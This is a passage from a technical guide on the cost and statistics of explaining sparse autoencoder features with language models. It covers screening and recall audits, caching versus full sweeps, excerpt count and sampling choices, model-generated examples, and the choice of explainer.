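| 50% | 99.8% | 66,189 | $1,555 | 2 | $39 |
| 100% | 100% | 131,072 | $3,080 | 0 | about $610 |

A team should keep lowering the threshold until finding the next wanted feature costs more than the feature is worth. The average cost per find is a poor guide because it is always lowest for the shortest list. Recovering all 262 missed features costs an average of $11 each, but the 192 closest to the threshold cost only $1.29 each. A team that values a find at $5 should therefore explain about 14,000 features, rather than 3,640 or the whole dictionary.

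### A screen with measured recall

Measuring a screen's recall requires evaluating the features it rejects. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, did this, but for only 141 features of Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. They counted a feature as interpretable if Claude Sonnet 4.6 could pick the odd one out of five protein fragments at least half the time, and 17 of the 141 passed.

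One screen uses stability, which measures how closely a feature matches features in two other dictionaries trained from different random starting points. The other uses residue precision, the share of a feature's activity that falls on its most common amino acid.

| Screen | Features judged | Interpretable features found | Judged per find |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 141 | 17 | 8.3 |
| Stability of at least 0.5 | 17 | 9 | 1.9 |
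| Residue precision of at least 0.5 | 25 | 14 | 1.8 |

The stability screen's recall and precision are both 53%. It cut the total cost of judging from $28.76 to $2.94 and the cost per find from $1.69 to $0.33. Costs fell partly because the judge wrote shorter answers about the stable features that the screen kept.

The eight lost features would have cost $3.23 each to recover. The bill also excludes the cost of training the two extra dictionaries. The stability screen made each find more expensive unless training both cost less than about $12 in total, and Jedryszek and Crook think the training would probably have cost more than judging all 141 features. The screen could save money on the full dictionary of 2,048 features, which they estimate would cost $420 to judge without it and $43 with it.

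Raising the stability threshold to 0.6 increased precision to 64% and lowered recall to 41%. Recall fell from 71% at a threshold of 0.35 to 29% at 0.70. Below about 0.25, the screen was of little use because it kept at least 72% of the features.

#### Misses of one kind

Recall was 53% overall but varied with the kind of feature. Stability kept six of the seven features that respond to an amino acid more or less wherever it occurs, but only three of the ten that respond to one in a particular context. It kept one of the five features for functional sites, such as the places where a protein binds zinc. These are probably the features a biologist would most want to find.

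Residue precision kept four of the five. Its advantage may be overstated because Jedryszek and Crook proposed it after seeing how the judge scored the same 141 features. The judge also relied heavily on which amino acids it was given. A simple rule that compared only the amino acids did slightly better than the judge at finding the odd one out, and it passed 16 of the same 17 features. The screen and the judge may therefore favour the same simple features, in which case the measured recall is too high an estimate for more complicated ones.

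### Auditing the rejects

A team can estimate how many features a screen has missed by explaining a random sample of the rejects. The worked example has about 127,400 rejects, and explaining 300 of them costs $7.

Suppose none of the 300 is wanted. If a share *p* of all rejects is wanted, the chance of drawing none in a sample of *n* is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For *n* = 300, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so 1% is the 95% upper bound. For other sample sizes, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Medical researchers use the same reasoning when a small trial finds no side effects. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a version for other confidence levels.

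A bound of 1% still allows more than 1,200 wanted features among the rejects. With 1,049 wanted features on the shortlist, recall could be as low as 45%. The screen has missed 262 features, but these make up only about 0.2% of the rejects, so the sample would contain none of them 54% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the team would need to explain about 1,450 rejects, which would cost $34.

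*Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* shows how much sample size can matter in a screen. The study screened for RNA patterns that occur in liver cancer but not in normal tissue. After it accounted for the size of the normal-tissue sample, the number of candidates with adequate support for their absence from normal tissue fell from 981 to 8 under one criterion.

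#### Repeating the audit until it passes

Lawyers face a similar problem when software selects documents for a lawsuit. They call the share of relevant documents among the rejects "elusion". A common procedure is to sample the rejects, accept the result if none is relevant, and otherwise retrain the software and sample again. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, explain that this procedure is biased because it tends to stop when a sample happens to look good.

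In the worked example, if a team adjusts its screen without improving it and takes up to three samples of 300, it has a 90% chance of seeing at least one empty sample. A team should therefore set the size of the final audit in advance and report every audit it ran.

The total sample size can also be misleading, because only the wanted features in a sample can be used to estimate recall. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate of recall. A random sample of 2,400 features from the example dictionary would contain about 24 wanted ones, so the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points, rather than the 2 points one might expect from a sample of 2,400.

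#### Setting the threshold from a sample

Lewis and colleagues propose a rule that avoids the bias and can also be used for features ranked by a screen. The rule is to explain a random sample of features from the whole dictionary before choosing a threshold, then lower the threshold until enough of the wanted features in the sample pass. For 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, all 14 must pass if the sample contains 14 wanted features, 28 if it contains 30, and 135 if it contains 158.

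A small sample is cheap, but it forces the threshold very low, which makes the shortlist longer. In the example, finding 14 wanted features takes about 1,400 explanations and finding 30 takes about 3,000. If the scores follow the two bell curves, the sample and the shortlist together cost roughly $310 with 14 wanted features and $270 with 30. Lewis and colleagues found the same effect with documents. For one topic, the worst total cost in 100 trials was 14 times higher with 14 relevant documents in the sample than with 30. The total eventually rises again as the sample grows, and with 158 wanted features it would be nearly $500.

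#### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

A missed feature is more likely to be just below the threshold than far below it, so an audit can learn more by sampling that region more heavily. Statisticians call the general method two-phase sampling. A cheap measurement on everything guides the choice of where to make an expensive one. Yang, Shepherd and colleagues (2021), in *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R*, give the standard formula for dividing a sample of *n* among groups:

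$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_i N_i S_i}$$

Here *N*<sub>h</sub> is the size of group *h* and *S*<sub>h</sub> is the standard deviation of the expensive measurement within it. For a yes-or-no measurement, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of wanted features in the group.

The rejects can be split into those that would have passed if the false-positive rate had been 20% and those that still would have failed. On the bell-curve assumption, the first group has about 23,600 features, 1% of them wanted. The second has 103,800, of which only about 26 are wanted. The formula assigns 852 of the 1,450 explanations to the first group and 598 to the second, while simple random sampling would put only about 268 in the first.

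The team must then weight the results. *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators* (2025) counts each sampled item as *N*<sub>h</sub>/*n*<sub>h</sub> items in its group. If the audit finds nine wanted features near the threshold and none further away, each of the nine counts for about 28 features, so the estimate is about 250 misses. Without the weights, finding nine in a sample of 1,450 would give an estimate of about 790.

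This design reduces the standard error of the estimate from about 152 misses to 105, about as much as doubling the sample would. It has two weaknesses:

- The team doesn't know the standard deviations in advance. Yang and colleagues recommend sampling in waves and updating the allocation after each one. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, develop a related method for very rare items, which changes the sampling probabilities as results come in.
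- The screen's scores may be misleading. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that focusing on uncertain cases gives noisy estimates when the measure of uncertainty is poor.

The sample should therefore always include rejects far from the threshold, especially if the screen might miss a whole kind of feature. It must also be large enough to contain several misses, since weighting can't make up for a lack of them. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found this problem with medical tests when the sample that doctors had checked included few of the patients the test had missed.

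### Sweep, cache or shortlist

Shortlists become less attractive when a team has many tasks. The team could instead explain the whole dictionary once and reuse the labels, or explain features only when a task needs them and cache the results.

At $86 per task, paying for a new shortlist each time costs more than the $3,080 sweep from the 36th task onward. Overlap between the shortlists makes no difference if the team pays again for features it has already explained. With a cache, it pays only for new ones. If a share *o* of each later shortlist is already in the cache, the team will have explained the whole dictionary after

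$$T = 1 + \frac{N/K - 1}{1 - o}$$

tasks. Even then, the cache has cost only as much as the sweep, because the team never pays for a feature twice. A sweep becomes cheaper than a cache only if it gets a better price, for example because an overnight run qualifies for half-price batch rates and urgent requests don't.

| Overlap with earlier shortlists | Sweep beats new shortlists | Cache has covered the dictionary | Half-price sweep beats cache |
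|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 tasks | 36 tasks | 18 tasks |
| 50% | 36 tasks | 71 tasks | 35 tasks |
| 90% | 36 tasks | 351 tasks | 171 tasks |

Features still need to be ranked for each task after a sweep, because a label doesn't show how much a feature contributes to a particular behaviour.

Falling prices are another reason to prefer the cache to a sweep, since a feature that nobody needs until next year will probably be cheaper to explain by then. A sweep of the largest dictionaries may be too expensive anyway.

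The best argument for a sweep is that it misses nothing that an explanation can reveal. Over 12 tasks like the worked example, shortlists would cost about $1,030 and miss about 3,100 wanted features, counting each task separately. A single sweep for all 12 tasks would cost $2,050 more, or about 65 cents per miss avoided, compared with $11 if the sweep were used for only one task.

Sometimes another group has already paid to explain most of the features on a shortlist. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), 113 of the 140 features selected for study already had an explanation on Neuronpedia. Explaining and testing the other 27 would cost 63 cents, at 2.35 cents each. But a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote all the existing explanations from the features' strongest examples, so a team that reuses the explanations should test at least a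 sample.

A fixed shortlist is still the simplest choice for a single study with a clear selection rule, as with Andrylie and colleagues' 540 language-specific features. A cache is usually better for a team that expects to return to the same dictionary, because it costs no more than separate shortlists and the team can extend it into a sweep.

### When to skip the screen

#### Searching for one feature

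Someone looking for a single safety-relevant feature, such as one that is active when a model deceives a user, needs recall far more than precision. The screen in the worked example would produce a shortlist of about 2,620 features for $62, but have a one-in-five chance of missing the feature. Lowering the threshold until the false-positive rate reached 20% would raise the cost to about $616 and reduce the chance of missing it to 2%.

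Adding a second screen and keeping every feature that passes either one can be cheaper if the two screens miss different features. If each has a recall of 80% and they miss features independently, the combined recall is 96%, for about $122. But screens often miss the same features. In Jedryszek and Crook's test, all nine interpretable features that passed the stability screen also passed on residue precision. Adding the stability screen to residue precision would have meant judging seven more features, none of them interpretable.

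Auditing a random sample of the rejects offers little reassurance about any particular feature, because the sample must contain 95% of the rejects to have a 95% chance of including it. If missing the feature could be serious and a sweep costs a few thousand dollars, the team should explain every feature. The team could still miss it if the explainer describes it badly. *Not all features are created equal* suggests that some features with no visible theme may represent concepts we have no words for.

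#### Averaging over a dictionary

A team that wants to know how interpretable a dictionary is on average, or what share of its features represent high-level concepts, can use a random sample without screening. At 2.35 cents per feature, a sample of 1,000 costs $23.50 and is enough to estimate any percentage to within about 3 percentage points, regardless of the dictionary's size.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) takes this approach to compare kinds of dictionary. It averages scores over 1,000 sampled features per method, including features whose explanations matched none of the text on which they were active. *ScopeSAE* (2026) instead draws 100 features from those that passed a filter on activation strength and number of excerpts, so its averages, like those of the filtered version of AIR, describe only the features that passed. A filter can change how two dictionaries rank if it removes more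 features from one than from the other.

A screen can make an average more precise if the team samples from both the passed and the rejected features and weights the results, but this isn't always the best use of the budget. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues, 2012) compared two ways to estimate how common a disease is. One screened people with a cheap test before giving some of them an accurate test, and the other gave the accurate test to a simple random sample. When the cheap test was right 80% of the time and the accurate one cost five times as much, the simple random sample was the better use of the same budget for diseases that affected 10% to 50% of people.

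## How many examples to show, and which ones

Showing the explainer 40 excerpts per feature instead of 10 improves the typical explanation slightly, and neither of the two main experiments found a benefit beyond 50. Choosing different excerpts has a similarly small effect on the median score, but it can turn a useless explanation of a single feature into a good one.

### From 10 examples to 60

Paulo and colleagues tried four amounts of evidence on more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B, with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer. The table gives median scores, with a range in brackets.

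| Examples shown | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 (0.62–0.85) | 0.71 (0.58–0.82) |
| 20 | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.72 (0.60–0.84) |
| 40 | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| 60 | 0.75 (0.66–0.85) | 0.73 (0.62–0.84) |

The ranges look like error bars, but they are interquartile ranges, which contain the middle half of the features. They show how much features differ from one another. The median itself is much less uncertain. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, its standard error is

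$$\text{SE} \approx 0.93\,\frac{\text{IQR}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where IQR is the width of the range and *n* is the number of features. With 500 features, this gives about 0.01 for every median in the table.

The difference between two medians then has a standard error of 0.011 to 0.014. The gain of 0.03 from 10 to 40 examples is more than twice that, so it is probably real. The steps between neighbouring rows and the drop at 60 are too small to distinguish from chance. Comparing each feature with itself across example counts would give a more precise answer, but the paper reports only medians and ranges.

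Showing 10 examples achieves nearly 90% of the improvement over chance that showing 40 does, where chance is the 0.51 that randomly assigned explanations score on both tests. The extra examples seem to help most where explanations are weak. Between 10 and 40 examples, the bottom of the range of fuzzing scores rises by 0.05 and the top by only 0.01.

### Sentences and worked examples

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, ran a similar experiment on 1,000 features of Gemma 2 2B, using whole sentences as evidence. They scored the explanations in several ways. Clarity, which Chen and colleagues also used, measures whether texts written from the explanation activate the feature. Responsiveness measures whether natural text containing the described concept activates the feature more than other text does. Purity measures whether the feature activates strongly only on that concept.

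They also varied the number of worked examples, which are sentences paired with a sample answer such as "Presence of the word 'all'." Worked examples show the explainer how to do the task but contain no evidence about the feature it has to explain.

| Sentences | Worked examples | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Cost per 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.67 | about $1.40 |
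| 15 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | $2.35 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.71 | about $4.70 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.70 | $2.13 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.72 | about $2.80 |
| 15 | 20 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.73 | $5.09 |

Puri and colleagues give dollar costs only where they vary the number of worked examples. The approximate figures are based on their token counts, priced at $1.50 per million tokens, the rate implied by most of their other figures.

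Fifteen sentences of evidence with five worked examples did as well as 50 sentences with two, for about 60% of the cost. The saving could be larger, because the caching discount applies only to the worked examples. A team with a bare prompt should therefore add a few worked examples before adding more evidence.

The paper doesn't report standard errors. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two averages over 1,000 features has a standard error of about 0.013. The gain in clarity from 5 to 50 sentences would be about three standard errors, and differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

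FADE's faithfulness score measures whether steering the model with a feature produces the described concept. It stayed at 0.17 or 0.18 however many sentences the explainer read. This makes sense, because more text that activates a feature gives little information about how the feature affects the output.

#### Do the two experiments disagree?

Paulo and colleagues conclude that the benefit of extra examples seems to level off, while Puri and colleagues describe a clear trend toward better descriptions. But both found a gain of a few hundredths in going from 10 or 15 examples to 40 or 50. Puri and colleagues never tested more than 50, so they couldn't have seen the levelling off, and Paulo and colleagues' evidence for it is a drop of 0.01 that may be noise.

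The experiments also used different examples, prompts and tests, so they can't be compared precisely. FADE's sentences average more than 32 tokens and come from the 1,000 that activate each feature most, whereas the other team's excerpts come from the whole range of activation.

No published ablation seems to use a 2026 explainer, so it is unclear whether current models make better use of long lists of examples. Most recent papers show fewer than 40. *DECODE* (2026), which studies why explanations fail, uses 20 per feature, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to 30.

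A team can also use its tokens to generate several candidate explanations and keep the one that scores highest. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) did this for individual weights of a model. The share of weights that counted as interpretable rose as the number of candidates increased from 1 to 100, then flattened. But the highest of 100 noisy scores will be high even if all the explanations are equally good, so the chosen explanation needs a second test on fresh text. Testing every candidate also takes far more tokens than showing more excerpts.

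### What thirty more examples cost

Showing 40 excerpts of 32 tokens instead of 10 adds 960 input tokens per feature. How much that matters depends on how thoroughly the team tests the explanations:

- If a pipeline runs both detection and fuzzing on 100 excerpts each, the scorer reads about 36,600 tokens, so the extra evidence makes up 2.5% of the total.
- In Chen and colleagues' pipeline, which pairs an expensive explainer with a cheap scorer, it adds about 0.17 cents to a total of 2.35, or 7%.
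- If nobody tests the explanations, it roughly doubles the bill. With EleutherAI's short prompt and 30-token replies, the cost at GPT-5.2's prices rises from about 0.17 to 0.34 cents per feature.

Markers and activation strengths may push each excerpt past 32 tokens in the prompt. Chen and colleagues' prompts average 4,000 tokens for 40 excerpts, which suggests about 90 tokens per excerpt. At that length, 30 more excerpts would account for about a fifth of their total cost.

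A team that tests each explanation on 100 or more excerpts should therefore show about 40 examples, because the extra examples cost little compared with the testing. A team that labels a whole dictionary without testing can reasonably show 10 and explain twice as many features for the same money. The choice hardly matters for a shortlist of 4,400 features, where the extra 960 tokens per feature cost about $7 in total. For all 524,288 features of the Llama dictionary, they would cost about $880.

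Leaving out the activation strengths also saves tokens. Paulo and colleagues found that listing them raised the median fuzzing and detection scores by only 0.01 each. When Puri and colleagues replaced the markers around active tokens with a list of numbers, the scores rose by 0.02 or 0.03 for dictionary features, a difference they don't consider statistically significant.

### Strongest, random or spread out

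A pipeline can pick excerpts in three common ways. Top sampling takes the excerpts on which the feature is most active. Random sampling draws from all the excerpts on which it is active. Quantile sampling sorts those excerpts by activation strength, divides them into equal groups and takes the same number from each. Paulo and colleagues compared all three and reported these medians:

| Sampling | Fuzzing | Detection |
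|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Random and quantile sampling do about equally well, as one would expect, since a random draw already takes about a tenth of its excerpts from each tenth of the range. Quantile sampling only reduces chance variation. Switching from top to quantile sampling raises the fuzzing score by 0.04 and the detection score by 0.02, which is about the same benefit as quadrupling the number of examples, at no extra cost.

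The difference is far larger for some features. One feature seems to fire on words that begin with "buff". The explanation generated from its strongest excerpts described a buffer as something that separates or protects, which was accurate for those excerpts but too narrow for the feature. It scored 0.80 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection. The explanation generated from a sample of the whole range also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.95 and 0.93.

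Another feature fires on descriptions of food, often leftovers. The explainer identified this from the top excerpts, and its explanation scored 0.89 in both fuzzing and detection. Given a sample from the whole activation range, it produced an explanation about prepositions, articles and words that signal possession or quantity, which scored 0.57 in fuzzing and 0.54 in detection. This explanation was too broad, probably because the weaker excerpts obscured a pattern that was clear in the strong ones.

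The medians depend on the test design. The researchers drew the activating test excerpts evenly from each tenth of the activation range, which favors explanations that cover weak activations. Explanations written from top excerpts were better at rejecting text on which the feature is inactive, and they lost accuracy mainly on weak activations. A team that cares only about strong activations, for example to raise an alarm when a feature fires strongly, may be better off with top sampling. But if it uses only top excerpts for both the explanation and the test, it won't detect explanations that are too narrow.

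A mixture protects against both failures. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows the explainer up to ten of the strongest excerpts and five from each quarter of the range. The strong excerpts should make the theme easy to see, and the others should show how far it extends. No one seems to have compared this mixture with plain quantile sampling.

Another option is to start with quantile sampling and write a second explanation from the top excerpts only if the first one scores poorly. In the test with 40 examples, a quarter of the features had a detection score below about 0.63, so retrying those would add roughly 25% to the cost.

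The retry shouldn't rely on embedding scores, although they take very little compute. An embedding score measures whether a small model places the explanation closer to active excerpts than to inactive ones. It was the only one of the three scores that ranked top sampling first (0.70, against 0.68 for quantile sampling).

#### The luck of the draw

Two random draws from the same corpus can give the same feature very different scores. van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

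$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

A value of 1 means that every feature gets the same score on every draw, and 0 means that the score depends entirely on the draw. They used about 250 features each from Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model. The second and third columns show the results of drawing new examples, and the last two show the results of rewording only the explanation.

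| Score | New draw, Pythia | New draw, Apertus | Reworded, Pythia | Reworded, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Simulation | -0.02 | -0.05 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The ten features with the best detection scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Averages over all features varied much less between draws. A single draw is therefore more reliable for comparing two dictionaries by their average scores than for picking out individual features.

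A new draw seems to have changed the test excerpts as well as the examples shown to the explainer, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the instability comes from those examples. The corpora were also very small. Each had 320,000 tokens (10,000 sequences of 32), about a thirtieth of what Paulo and colleagues used, so many features would have had few examples to draw from. Larger corpora and longer tests would probably give steadier scores.

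van der Ben and colleagues recommend that papers report the number of examples, how the researchers selected them and how many independent draws they made. A team that needs a few reliable features could score its best candidates on a second draw and keep only those that do well on both.

### How long an excerpt should be

Excerpt length makes little difference to the typical feature's score. Paulo and colleagues tried three lengths, and the median fuzzing score stayed between 0.74 and 0.76.

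Short excerpts may not be enough for every feature. The subject model processed stretches of 256 tokens, but the explainer received only 32 of them. If a feature fires because of something 100 tokens earlier, the cause is missing from the excerpt and the activation looks arbitrary. A scorer with equally short excerpts has the same problem. The researchers expected their pipeline to miss such features and left them for future work.

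Longer excerpts don't have to cost more if the team shows fewer of them. Ten excerpts of 128 tokens contain as much text as 40 excerpts of 32 tokens. Since the typical explanation's score drops by only about 0.03 when the explainer sees 10 examples instead of 40, a pipeline could use short excerpts by default and retry the low-scoring features with a few long ones.

Where the active token sits in the example also matters. These language models process text from left to right, so nothing after a token can affect whether a feature fires on it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore shows only the active token and up to 32 tokens before it. The text after the token may help explain features that are easier to describe by their effects, because it shows what the model was probably about to predict. AIR, the screening method described earlier, chooses a separate window for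 each feature.

### Near misses

Excerpts on which the feature is inactive can show the explainer where a pattern stops. Many explanations get this boundary wrong. Puri and colleagues describe a feature for having something "under one's belt" that the explainer labelled "belt". Another explanation mentions the token "self" in program code, but the feature is inactive on some uses of "self" and also activates on other tokens.

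Random inactive text would hardly have helped in either case. Most features fire on fewer than 0.1% of tokens, as Paulo and colleagues point out, so a random excerpt usually has nothing in common with the active ones. An excerpt about a leather belt, on which the "under one's belt" feature is silent, would have been much more informative. A program can find such near misses in several ways:

- It can search for the feature's favourite tokens in places where the feature is inactive, as Bricken and colleagues did.
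- It can take excerpts that activate a different feature with a similar direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does this to make its tests harder.
- It can take excerpts on which the feature responds but stays below its activation threshold.

Five near misses of 32 tokens each would cost less than 0.03 cents at GPT-5.2's input price. In Andrylie and colleagues' study, they might also have helped with the two features whose explanations left out English.

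There is little direct evidence that near misses improve scores. van der Ben and colleagues cite Paulo and colleagues as finding that inactive examples make explanations more sensitive and less specific. But that finding seems to come from an experiment that compared top excerpts with excerpts from the whole range, and all of these excerpts activate the feature. A team could test the effect of near misses by explaining a few hundred features with and without them.

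### Rare features

A rare feature may not have 40 excerpts to show. If a feature fires on a share *f* of tokens and the corpus has *T* tokens, the expected number of activations is

$$E = fT$$

The table shows how quickly this becomes a problem. The third column gives the corpus size needed to expect 90 activations, enough for 40 evidence examples and the 50 active excerpts in a 100-excerpt test. The last column gives the cost of running Gemma 2 9B with all 42 of its large dictionaries over that corpus, at the earlier estimate of $320 per billion tokens.

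| The feature fires once per | Activations in 10 million tokens | Corpus needed for 90 | Cost of the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1,000 | 0.9 million tokens | $0.30 |
| 100,000 tokens | 100 | 9 million | $3 |
| 1 million tokens | 10 | 90 million | $29 |
| 10 million tokens | 1 | 900 million | $290 |

These figures are averages, so a feature expected to fire ten times has a 46% chance of firing fewer than ten times, if its activations are independent. In practice, activations often cluster in a few documents, which leaves fewer distinct excerpts than the formula suggests. The cost covers all the features in the dictionaries together. Storage need not grow in proportion to the amount of text, because the program can keep a random sample of excerpts for each feature and discard the rest.

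Paulo and colleagues ran dictionaries of 131,072 features over 10 million tokens. On average, 30% of the features in each layer fired no more than 200 times, and half of those never fired. Two hundred activations are enough for 40 evidence examples and a test if they fall in different excerpts, so the share of features with too little evidence was probably between 15% and 30%. In the dictionaries with 16,000 features, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times.

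Choosing text that better matches the training data can help as much as adding more text. The share of features that never fired fell from 15% to 5% when the researchers used 1,024-token passages, the length used to train the dictionaries, instead of 256-token passages. Switching to the Pile, which is closer to the training text, while keeping the 256-token passages helped even more.

Cleaning the corpus can also remove a concept from it. Puri and colleagues split their text into sentences and filtered it, which removed line breaks. One feature in their dictionary fires on line breaks, so the explainer received only unrelated sentences. It described the feature as mathematical expressions and significant numerical values, even though they had instructed it to answer "NO CONCEPT FOUND" if the sentences had no common theme.

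If only ten excerpts exist, the team has to divide them between writing the explanation and testing it. Five are often enough to write the explanation. In FADE's experiment, 5 sentences gave an average clarity of 0.56, compared with 0.60 for 50, although rare features may not behave like average ones. Testing takes far more than five, because if a scorer recognizes 75% of a feature's active excerpts in the long run, the share it recognizes in a sample of five has a standard error of 19 percentage points. A team that collects more text for a rare feature should therefore use most of it for testing.

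### Examples written by a model

Instead of searching for text that activates a feature, a team can have a model write some. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a model to do this and call it a MAEM, short for Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel. It starts as a copy of the subject model, Qwen3.6 27B. Its input is a direction *v* in the residual stream, the vector of activations that each layer reads and adds to. Its output is a short text *x*, which gets the score

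$$s(v,x) = \max_t \cos\bigl(v,\, h_t(x)\bigr)$$

where *h*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) is the subject model's activation on token *t* of the text. The score is high if at least one token produces an activation that points in nearly the same direction as *v*. The researchers first trained the MAEM on eight million pairs of directions and texts, then used reinforcement learning to increase a version of this score computed over the last 16 tokens.

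#### Steering vectors

The method works very well on steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its output toward a concept. The team built vectors for 334 known concepts and had a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, pick the right concept from a list of ten, based on texts from one method at a time.

| Source of the texts | One text | Eight texts |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 94% | 96% |
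| Strongest excerpts from 10 million tokens | 43% | 61% |
| Labelled texts about the concept | 96% | 99% |

A single generated text was far more informative than eight corpus excerpts, and nearly as informative as a text that someone had already labelled with the concept. Both kinds of example gave less accurate results outside ordinary prose. For computer code, eight generated texts were enough to identify 70% of the concepts, compared with 21% for eight excerpts. For mathematics, the figures were 42% and 32%.

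#### Dictionary features

The result reverses for dictionary features. De Schamphelaere and colleagues took 512 features from a 131,072-feature dictionary for the same model and had Claude Sonnet 5 explain each one from 16 examples. The examples were either the strongest excerpts from a 10-million-token corpus or the 16 strongest of 64 generated texts. Claude Sonnet 5 then tested the explanations on other corpus text.

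| | Corpus excerpts | Generated texts |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Fuzzing | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Active excerpts the scorer accepted | 71% | 38% |
| Inactive excerpts the scorer rejected | 91% | 99% |

The explanations from generated texts were too narrow. With them, the scorer almost never accepted an inactive excerpt, but it missed most of the active ones. The generated texts were too similar to one another. A measure of how many distinct texts a set of eight contains averaged 2.2 for the generated sets and 2.9 for the corpus sets. The researchers suspect that the texts for one feature show only one side of it. When they picked the 16 most varied of the 64 texts instead of the strongest, the detection score rose only to 0.69. Weak texts weren't the cause, since for 30% of the features, the best of eight generated texts was expected to activate the feature more strongly than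 anything in the corpus.

This also helps explain why the same method did so well on steering vectors. Picking a concept from a list of ten requires only the general idea, which one good example can convey, while detection requires an explanation that covers every kind of text that activates the feature.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the generated texts. Each corpus excerpt was 64 tokens long and the generated texts were shorter, so the explainer saw about 1,021 tokens per feature from the excerpts and about 545 from the generated texts. But in the earlier experiment, halving the evidence from 40 examples to 20 lowered the scores by only 0.02, so the shortage of text probably explains little of the 0.13 gap. The test excerpts also came from ordinary text, which favours explanations written from ordinary text. On the other hand, the explainer refused to describe 56 of the 512 features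 from generated texts, compared with 6 from corpus excerpts. If those refusals count as guesses, the gap in detection grows to 0.15.

Generated texts would be most valuable for rare features, but the method fails most often on them. In the rarest quarter of the sample, at least one of eight texts activated the feature only 62% of the time, compared with 97% or more in the other three quarters. For 6.5% of all the features, none of the 64 texts activated the feature. In the rarest quarter of a much larger dictionary, with two million features, at least one of eight texts worked only 18% of the time.

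A MAEM takes 3.35 seconds to generate 64 texts for one feature on an Nvidia H200 GPU. At an assumed $3 an hour, that costs about 0.28 cents, slightly more than the price of having GPT-5.2 read 40 excerpts of 32 tokens. The cost is modest for a shortlist, but generating texts for all 131,072 features would take about 122 GPU-hours. One pass over the corpus, by comparison, supplies excerpts for every feature. A MAEM therefore makes most sense for directions that don't come from a dictionary, such as steering vectors.

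If a rare feature has only a few known excerpts, it may be better to ask an ordinary language model to write variations on them. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried this with 16 corpus excerpts per feature, and the new texts were more varied than the corpus excerpts (3.4 distinct texts out of eight). One forward pass through the subject model can show whether each new text activates the feature, and those that don't can serve as near misses. The team should still keep a few real excerpts for the test, because the variations reflect the language model's guess about what the feature responds to.

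## Choosing the explainer: one call, a trained model or an agent

The cheapest way to explain a feature is a single call to a general-purpose language model, which can cost less than 0.02 cents. A team can also train a model for the job, or use an agent that runs experiments on the feature before it settles on an explanation. An agent can cost up to $1.70 per explanation, 10,000 times as much as the cheapest call, and the evidence that it explains features better is mixed.

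### One call to a general model

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) counted the tokens in three kinds of prompt for 130 GPT-2 features and calculated their cost at the prices of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o at the time.

| Prompt | Input tokens | Output tokens | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of tokens with activations, 5 examples | 1,376 | 9 | 0.021 cents | 0.35 cents |
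| Text with active tokens marked, 20 examples | 1,007 | 30 | 0.017 cents | 0.28 cents |
| Structured format, 10 examples | 1,230 | 33 | 0.020 cents | 0.34 cents |

At OpenAI's November 2026 prices, the marked-text prompt would cost about 0.012 cents with GPT-6 Luna and 0.23 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol, if neither model uses reasoning tokens.

The prompt mattered more than the model. On 520 features, average clarity with the marked-text prompt was 0.71 for GPT-4o mini and 0.73 for GPT-4o, which costs 17 times as much. With the larger model, the detection score stayed at 0.86 and the fuzzing score fell from 0.89 to 0.85. With the token-list prompt, GPT-4o raised clarity from 0.45 to 0.59, still well below the smaller model's 0.71 with marked text. A team should therefore improve its prompt before paying for a larger explainer.

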